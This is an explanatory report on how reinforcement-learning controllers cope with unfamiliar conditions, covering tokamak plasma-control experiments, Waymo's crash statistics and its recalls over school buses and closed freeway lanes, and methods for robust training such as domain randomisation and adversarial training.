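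*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) presents a policy that researchers trained using a model learned from recorded data instead of a conventional physics simulator. On HL-3, the policy adapted without retraining when the researchers changed the target for triangularity, which describes how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy learned from past discharges under PID control. Both approaches avoid errors in a physics simulator, but recordings of a working controller contain little about states that it rarely reached.

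The EXL-50U experiments show how a reinforcement learning controller can perform when a plasma leaves its training conditions. Of 251 recent discharges on this machine, 95 had ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control made up 77 percent of the causes its operators identified. After the simulations described earlier, Xing and colleagues used their policy to control the plasma's height during parts of more than ten discharges. The plasma remained stable during those periods.

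In seven discharges, the policy took over after 100 milliseconds of PID control and ran for the next 100 milliseconds. The average error was typically between 1 and 5 millimetres for both controllers, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven discharges. The plasma current was nearly constant during these periods. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the current fell. The plasma then drifted away from its target and began to oscillate more strongly.

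Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training, and they expect that fixing it will take more than their correction for accumulated error. The current falls during every planned shutdown, and the plasma in SPARC may also be less stable then, so a controller that works only at constant current would not be enough on its own.

Their simulator also needed different corrections for different discharges. To reproduce recorded behaviour under PID control, the researchers had to add noise and multiply the simulator's height signal by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another. Without these corrections, the simulation of the second discharge tended to lose control of the plasma, although the real machine had kept it under control. Developers can correct a simulator after a discharge, but a frozen policy has to control the next discharge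 before anyone has measured how it differs from the simulation.

### A thousand simulated start-ups

In most experiments, the learned controller takes over a fully formed plasma. In an October 2026 simulation of EAST, Adishchev and colleagues instead trained a policy to start with a small plasma that rests against the inner wall, raise its current and density, and move it off the wall into a shape with two X-points. The policy then had to hold that shape until the end of a 1.2-second episode.

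They tested the policy on 1,024 combinations of targets for current, density and shape, which they spread evenly over the range used in training. The plasma reached the intended kind of shape in 86 percent of cases and still had it at the end in 58 percent. The results depended strongly on the target current:

| Target current | Formed the shape | Held it for at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
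|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The researchers believe the failures at high current have a physical or engineering cause. The simulated plasma had no external heating, and a high current in a narrow plasma may not be achievable without it. If so, no controller could have reached those targets, and the overall percentages understate how well the policy performed.

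This explanation fits the failures to form the shape, about 95 percent of which occurred in the highest current range. It fits the failures to hold the shape less well. Of the roughly 430 episodes that didn't end with the shape intact, about 180 had target currents below 300 kiloamperes, where the policy had nearly always formed the shape. Holding a shape is harder than forming it, so the policy could fail in this region even though Adishchev and colleagues describe it as reliably reachable.

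Failures in this test included both disruptions and runs stopped because the current was more than 50 kiloamperes from its target or part of the boundary was more than 20 centimetres away. The researchers consider the policy accurate enough for planning discharges but not for controlling a real plasma, partly because its X-points were typically about 8 centimetres off.

The 1,024 tests varied the policy's targets much more than the system it controlled. Every episode began from the same plasma, and the policy ran each scenario once. The results therefore show which targets the policy can reach in this simulator, but they don't measure how well it tolerates a different plasma or a faulty coil.

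### Changed physics at ITER's scale

The November 2026 study *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* did change the simulated tokamak during testing. Its policy controlled the stored energy and safety factor of an ITER-scale plasma by adjusting the plasma current, beam power and elongation. During each 200-second test, some plasma properties drifted at random, and the actuators' output didn't exactly match the policy's commands.

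With the same physics as in training, the policy brought both quantities within 5 percent of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors more weight, was 3.2 percent. Most of the 15 failures occurred when the current and beam power were at their upper limits, so limited hardware was at least part of the cause. The policy also reached one target from 12 starting states, although the safety factor was always 2 to 5 percent too low.

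The researchers then replaced the model of how heat moves through the plasma and, at the same time, changed the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The controller was not retrained. Its error was 5.3 percent in one altered simulation and about 4.3 percent in the other. For targets outside the training range, the error was 5.3 and 5.4 percent.

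These modest increases are encouraging, because nobody knows exactly how heat will move through ITER's plasma. But the overall error was 5.3 percent, so at least some results fell outside the 5 percent tolerance. The study also covers only two altered plants and a policy from a single training run. Its simulation didn't model how the coils produce the requested current and shape, and it started with a plasma already in H-mode. The study therefore tested the slow control of energy and current, but not the fast corrections that keep the plasma away from the wall.

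### When the measurement is wrong

The same study tested a biased sensor. The target for the stored energy was 270 megajoules, and halfway through the run the researchers added a constant error $b$ to the measurement:

$$W_{\text{measured}} = W_{\text{true}} + b.$$

The policy adjusted the plasma until the measured energy was close to 270 megajoules again. The true energy therefore settled near $270 - b$:

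| Sensor error | Measured energy | True energy | True energy compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ | 18% too high |
| −25 MJ | 271 MJ | 296 MJ | 10% too high |
| None | 272 MJ | 272 MJ | 1% too high |
| +25 MJ | 273 MJ | 248 MJ | 8% too low |
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ | 17% too low |

In all five cases, the measured energy and the safety factor were within 5 percent of their targets. An operator watching only these two values would think the controller was working well, even when the plasma held nearly a fifth too much or too little energy. Fusion power varies roughly with the square of the plasma's pressure, so the plasma at 223 megajoules would produce about a third less power than intended. At 318 megajoules, it would produce almost 40 percent more, and a disruption would release more heat onto the wall.

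The researchers present the test as evidence that the policy responds to measurements rather than repeating memorised settings. The test supports that conclusion, but a policy with memorised settings would have left the true energy almost unchanged when the sensor failed. Both the learned policy and a PID controller rely on sensor feedback to protect against changes in the plant, so both pass the sensor's errors on to the plasma.

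A controller could detect such an error by comparing measurements. If the measured energy jumps by 50 megajoules while the heating and the current stay the same, a sensor fault is more likely than a real change in the plasma. The policy received its own current, power and elongation settings, so it had some of the information it needed. But its training included no errors in the measured energy, and nothing in the reward would have trained it to discount that measurement.

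### Comparing methods on the same data

Results from different tokamaks are hard to compare because the tasks, simulators and measures of error all differ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker et al., 2026) describes RL4F, a benchmark in which every method uses the same data and tasks. It uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions on the system it will control. The four tasks are to control how the plasma's rotation, density, temperature and pressure vary from its centre to its edge.

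The benchmark simulates the tokamak with 25 neural networks trained on about 18,000 DIII-D discharges from nearly a decade. Bao and colleagues used these networks to generate recordings, trained policies with 12 methods, and tested the policies on 300 other discharges simulated by the same networks. No method was best at all four tasks. One method, RAMBO, tries to make a policy robust by training it against a model that an adversary has made less favourable. It had the lowest error for rotation but the highest for density and temperature, about twice that of a policy that only imitated the recordings.

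A method designed for robustness can therefore perform badly even when nothing unexpected happens. RL4F doesn't yet show which policies would perform best on a different plant, because the networks that generated the training data also serve as the test plant. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other tokamaks. They also report that policies trained on the same group of networks have worked on DIII-D, so the model is at least realistic enough for some tasks.

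### How the evidence compares with a power plant

The experiments on DIII-D and EXL-50U described above include about 27 discharges. A policy that lost control once in every ten discharges would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting through 27 without a failure, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in ten. ITER is allowed disruptions, from all causes, in only 1 percent of its pulses at full power. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller meets that limit would take about 300 consecutive pulses without a disruption, all with the same controller and under representative conditions. The 27 discharges involved several policies, and each policy controlled only part of a discharge.

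The difference in duration is larger still. The 3-second test on DIII-D lasted three times as long as a training episode, but a 15-minute pulse in a plant such as ARC would last 300 times as long as the test. Even if all 27 discharges had included 3 seconds of learned control, the total would be 81 seconds, less than a tenth of one ARC pulse. Slow changes, such as a drifting sensor or a current profile that becomes unstable over several minutes, don't have time to develop in tests this short.

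Some conditions in a power plant have no equivalent in these experiments. Fusion reactions will provide most of the plasma's heating, so a change in pressure will also change the heating. Neutrons will damage equipment near the plasma. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) expect that many of the sensors used for conventional control would not survive in a plant. Their concerns about reinforcement learning also include the transfer from simulation to reality and the protection of the machine. In their experiments on TCV, a neural network only proposed coil currents, and conventional controllers kept the plasma stable.

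A power plant would be easier to control than an experiment in one respect, because it would repeat a few well-tested scenarios, while researchers change the plasma's shape, heating and current from one discharge to the next. Subbotin and colleagues therefore suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and treating everything outside it as a failure that activates the machine's protection. A learned controller would then need less variety in its training, but it would have to work within that range for thousands of hours. Tests of that length are impossible on DIII-D, whose discharges last seconds. A first step would be to run one frozen policy through many complete pulses on EAST, which has sustained a plasma for more than 1,000 seconds.

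## How have self-driving systems performed in unfamiliar situations?

Waymo's driverless cars have had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operate. But the cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, sometimes after an update meant to fix the problem. Reinforcement learning has made driving policies more robust in simulation, but no simulator includes every situation that occurs on real roads.

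### What reinforcement learning contributes to driving

Companies publish little about how much their cars' driving relies on reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that learns from driving data, a simulator where the driving policy improves through reinforcement learning, and separate software on the car that checks the planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, presents a model that plans a path and explains its reasons in words. The model first learns from examples, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards sound explanations and actions that match them.

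Deployed cars also rely on features that engineers added for particular situations and on remote staff who give the cars guidance. The recall reports discussed below don't attribute Waymo's failures to a training method. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about learned driving as a whole, and only research shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

### Adding reinforcement learning to imitation

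The simplest way to train a driving policy is imitation, in which a network learns to do what human drivers did in recorded situations. This works well in ordinary traffic because the recordings contain many examples of it. But careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A policy that drifts slightly off course may soon reach a situation that none of its training examples covers.

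In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google tested whether reinforcement learning could help. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, with an objective that combined both methods. In simplified form, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

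The rewards $r_t$ penalise collisions and leaving the road. The term with $\lambda$ increases with the probability the policy gives to the action $a$ that the human driver took in situation $s$ of the recordings $D$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely the policy has to follow human drivers.

The researchers grouped their test scenarios by the likelihood of a collision. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone, a large improvement that still left about six failures for every ten. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake or swerve in response to the policy's driving.

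### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple without human driving data. The policy learned in Gigaflow, a simulator that fills its roads with copies of the policy. The copies have different vehicles and reward weights, so some drive more aggressively than others. Gigaflow can simulate 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving.

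One self-driving system beat the best earlier results on three independent driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded scenes with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or about 4.6 million kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour.

These results suggest that developers may not have to foresee difficult situations. Blocked lanes and awkward merges arose without anyone scripting each one, because many simulated drivers with different aims shared the same roads. Training was long enough that a once-in-a-million-kilometres event would have occurred about 1,600 times. The policy also coped with human drivers, whom it had never encountered, so it withstood at least one real distribution shift. If this approach keeps working at larger scales, robustness may depend more on the amount and variety of experience than on developers' lists of hard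 cases.

The argument applies only to situations that the simulator can produce. A policy can't learn to stop for school buses in a simulator that has none, however long it trains. Gigaflow also gave the policy the positions of nearby road users, so the policy never had to handle a camera missing a pedestrian. And the Go program KataGo, which also trained against itself, had a weakness that went unnoticed for years. The variety among Gigaflow's drivers should reduce the risk of a similar weakness, but measuring by how much would require a deliberate search for drivers that the policy handles badly, like the search that found KataGo's weakness.

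*Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained driving policies in simulation on thousands of recorded traffic scenes. In 10,000 new scenes of the same kind, the policies reached their goals 99.8 percent of the time and collided or left the road less than 0.8 percent of the time. They were only partly robust in scenes unlike those in training. A few minutes of further training nearly eliminated the failures, but developers can use that remedy only after learning which scenes cause them.

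### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes in which anyone reported an injury, the rates per million miles are:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
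| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less frequent than with human drivers. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. The low count could be partly luck, but even 9 crashes, roughly the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, would be about 85 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026), covering more than 220 million miles through March, gave almost the same results.

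The advantage varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent and injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 percent less frequent, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent less frequent. The counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The table also gives some evidence of robustness. Waymo's rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 in five areas with different streets and traffic, while the human rate varied more than threefold. However, Waymo prepares for each new city, so the city is at least partly familiar when the public service starts. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

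### How good is the comparison?

Waymo's human benchmark starts with the number of police-reported passenger vehicle crashes per mile in the counties where its cars drive, on the same kinds of roads, excluding freeways. The company then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this last correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

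The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and none of the cities has much snow. It describes existing traffic rather than careful drivers in new cars. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxis or with unimpaired drivers but lacks data on how far they drive. The analysis leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid a robotaxi and hits a kerb. The human data leaves out such crashes too.

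*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, so IIHS reviewed 736 crashes of several companies' cars and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. 22 percent qualified, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

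This method depends on the researchers' judgement, but small mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly discarded more than two-thirds of its reportable crashes. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, which makes their crash rate look lower than it is.

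Austin was an exception, with a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, the last year of the study, so the sample was small enough for a single crash to change the rate considerably. In Waymo's newer data, Austin has one of the largest reductions in injury crashes. The two analyses differ more on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. They cover different years and kinds of crash, so the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers is less certain than whether it has one.

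This comparison is possible only for Waymo. Other companies must report crashes, but they don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for such a bus but drove on before the arm retracted. It was the first known case of a fault that led to a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

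NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the fault arose. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses. These features caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room. In effect, the update to the prediction software caused a distribution shift for the features that prevent blocking, which responded sensibly to incorrect predictions.

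Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred.

The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

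These figures show that the fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The fault was widespread for about 9 weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks afterwards. If 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly number would have fallen by well over half, even excluding the summer holidays. The fleet also grew, so the number per vehicle would have fallen further. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

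Some later incidents may also have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

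In this case, the software detected its uncertainty and requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer. A better driving policy might not have needed help. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so having a human driver did not guarantee safety either.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents from the spring of 2026. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, after those changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

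According to the report, the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem. The second would require changing how the software ranks hazards, much as a reinforcement learning policy would need a different reward. Waymo changed both recognition and ranking, made its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

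The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

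California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", particularly to construction workers. It referred to three cars that entered a closure on US 101 and another that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic on a different freeway. The three cars entered the closure on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It is still working on a permanent remedy. None of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn recall caused a collision or an injury.

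The freeway ban can restore reliability without improving the driving policy, because it limits the cars to roads where they have a better record. But it makes trips longer and loses the company business. It also works only if the company can tell in advance which roads to avoid.

### Hand signals and floods

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember that the officer was there and wait. To do the same, a learned controller has to keep track of an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it. Waymo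 completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

Self-driving cars' handling of flooded roads led to a recall in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that had detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. That response was too weak, so testing whether a car can recognise unusual conditions does not establish that it will handle them safely.

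### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV. The car responded to the child but may have been driving too fast for the surroundings. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

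Waymo said at the time that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child. The company estimated that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14. If so, the car's fast reaction probably prevented a worse injury.

But the comparison takes the approach speed as given. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow from speed $v_1$ to $v_2$ is proportional to $v_1^2 - v_2^2$. A car that began braking at the same point could therefore have stopped completely from

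$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ miles an hour.}$$

The car might have avoided the collision by approaching about 1 mile an hour more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether it was cautious enough, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. There were several cues to slow down, and a policy that reacts well to a visible child but gives those cues too little weight will keep having to make emergency stops.

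### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

The crash rate averages over every mile, and most miles are ordinary. Let $m_i$ be how often a car meets situation $i$ per million miles, $f_i$ the chance that it mishandles the situation, and $h_i$ the chance that mishandling it injures someone. The injury-crash rate is then

$$R = \sum_i m_i f_i h_i.$$

A repeated failure has a large $f_i$. It has little effect on $R$ if the situation is rare or usually ends without harm.

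Waymo's average injury-crash rate is too insensitive to show whether its cars stop for school buses. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, and that one in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child. A car that never stopped for them would injure one child every 10 million miles, or 0.1 per million miles. That would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, still about 80 percent below the human rate.

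In Austin, Waymo's cars have had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but they have illegally passed school buses often enough for the school district to complain to federal investigators. The low crash rate is good evidence that the cars handle common hazards well, but weak evidence about how they handle school buses, because nearly all illegal passes end without a collision.

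The freeway incidents don't affect the comparison either, because its human benchmark covers only surface streets. Even on surface streets, a car could drive within a few metres of workers without changing the crash rate, as long as it didn't hit anything. A regulator that looked only at the crash rate would not see this danger until someone was hurt.

Failure rates should be calculated separately for rare situations, such as illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses. This requires counting the times the cars stopped for such buses as well as the times they didn't. Comparable figures for human drivers would also help, since the five other vehicles in the Austin video suggest that people do badly as well.

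### One fault in thousands of cars

Cars with identical software are much more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but the same software tends to give the same command in nearly the same scene. When a single event makes many vehicles fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

If 100 cars pass a lane closure and each independently has a 1 percent chance of entering it, the chance that seven or more enter is less than one in 10,000. If the cars instead share software that misreads 1 percent of closures, the average error rate is the same, but all 100 cars enter each closure that the software misreads.

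Waymo's incidents look more like shared failures than independent ones. Of the 13 freeway incidents in the spring recall report, 12 happened on two days: five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May. In November the cars entered closed lanes in two groups of three. Construction workers may therefore see more cars follow the first one through the cones. A power cut that turns off a whole city's traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can also cause the same problem for many cars at once.

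Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one correction improves every car. Waymo installed its school-bus and spring freeway updates across its fleet in less than two weeks each. But an update can spread a new fault just as widely, as the August 2025 release did. Waymo finished the school-bus repair eight weeks after the first known incident. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, the fleet would drive 32 million miles in that time.

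Releasing new software to a few cars first can limit the damage from a fault, but those cars may not encounter the rare situation that triggers it. The August release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known school-bus incident happened about a week later.

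## Which training methods make a controller more robust, and at what cost?

Researchers make learned controllers more robust by training them on many versions of the system being controlled, on its worst version, or against an opponent. They can also give bad outcomes more weight during training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *RobustRLlib* that robust methods outperformed standard ones at every level of disturbance, but their advantage halved as the disturbances grew. Robust training can make a controller slower or more cautious.

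### A fast action and a cautious one

Suppose a controller can choose between two actions. The fast action pays 10, but with probability $p$ it fails and costs 100 instead. The cautious action always pays 7. The fast action's average is

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p.$$

At $p = 0.02$, the fast action's average is 7.8, so ordinary training chooses it. If $p$ may be as high as 0.10, the fast action's worst-case average is −1, so a robust policy chooses the cautious action.

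If $p$ is 0.02, the cautious policy gives up 0.8 in reward per episode, about 10 percent of the reward it could get. If $p$ is 0.10, caution gains 8 per episode. The cautious policy is therefore better on average if the chance that $p$ is 0.10 rather than 0.02 is more than 1 in 11.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over many versions of the plant. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as

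$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right],$$

where $\xi$ stands for the simulator's parameters, such as friction or coil strength, and $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi_\theta$ in a plant with those parameters. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values of $\xi$ from the distribution $p(\xi)$. Training then proceeds as usual.

The method is simple and widely used. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists a drone and a robot hand that turned a Rubik's Cube among the method's successes. The DIII-D controllers described earlier were trained this way, and *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) randomised the physics in a simulation of SPARC to train a policy for shutting down the plasma.

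The earlier example of an error that grows by 20 percent per step shows what randomisation changes. With a correction of strength $k$ and a plant gain $g$, each step multiplies the error by $1.2 - kg$. If the simulator always uses a gain of 1, minimising the squared error after one step gives $k = 1.2$, and the loop is stable for gains up to 1.83. If the gain varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.6, the best correction is

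$$k = \frac{1.2\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]} \approx 1.07,$$

and the loop is stable up to a gain of 2.05. In return, the controller is less precise at a gain of exactly 1, where 13 percent of the error remains after one step instead of none.

Randomising the gain gives less protection against other changes. If measurements arrive one step late, the error grows by 10 percent per step with the original correction and still grows by 3.5 percent per step with the new one.

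Because domain randomisation maximises an average, it can also produce a controller that performs badly in rare plants inside its range. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 in 95 percent of the simulated plants and 0.10 in the other 5 percent. The fast action averages 7.36 across all plants, so the controller learns to choose it, although it loses on average in the plants where $p$ is 0.10. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

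In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how a walking robot copes with a change that randomisation left out. They trained policies for a 100-kilogram humanoid while varying its mass, joint damping, ground friction and other properties. In a simulation with a target speed of 0.8 metres per second, the policies averaged 0.42 under normal conditions and 0.17 when joint friction and damping were at the edge of their ranges. The researchers then made the joints springy, which they had never been in training. The robot collapsed under two of the three policies and stood still under the third.

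### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a plant by its states, the available actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones and maximises the return in the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi; P).$$

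Chen and colleagues credit the classical form to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

To solve the problem, an algorithm calculates a value $v(s)$ for each state $s$, the discounted reward that the controller can guarantee from there. These values satisfy a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

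$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

The algorithm starts with a guess for every value, calculates the right-hand side for each state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error at least halves every 69 rounds.

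This works only if the set $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. The uncertainty in real plants often isn't rectangular. Suppose a tokamak's coils are either 20 percent stronger or 20 percent weaker than expected throughout a discharge. A rectangular set also contains plants whose coils are too weak whenever the plasma is far from its target and too strong whenever it is close, so the policy has to handle those too.

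*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one unknown probability governs two states. With rewards between −1 and 1, a policy that takes this link into account can guarantee an average reward of 0.25, while the best policy for the corresponding rectangular uncertainty set, which lets the probability vary independently in each state, guarantees 0.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows moderately with its size. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that the full problem is also NP-hard, even for convex sets. Designers therefore often accept a rectangular set and the extra caution it brings.

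In exchange, engineers get a guarantee about every plant in the set. If they build the set from data so that it contains the real plant with 95 percent probability, the real return is at least the calculated worst case with at least 95 percent probability.

The guarantee covers the average return in each plant, so a single episode can still end in a large loss. If $p$ can't exceed 0.025, the fast action's worst-case average is 7.25. The robust policy then chooses the fast action and may lose 100 in one episode out of 40. The exact method also needs a value for every state. A plasma described by 100 measurements with ten levels each has $10^{100}$ states, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the values, and the exact guarantee no longer holds.

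### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the list of possible plants with an opponent that learns to cause trouble. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller $\mu$ and an adversary $\nu$ on the same reward, which the controller maximises and the adversary minimises:

$$\max_\mu\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t^{\mu}, a_t^{\nu})\right].$$

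The algorithm trains the controller for a number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then trains the adversary while the controller stays fixed, and repeats. In the simulations, the adversary pushed on chosen parts of a robot, such as the feet of a two-legged walker.

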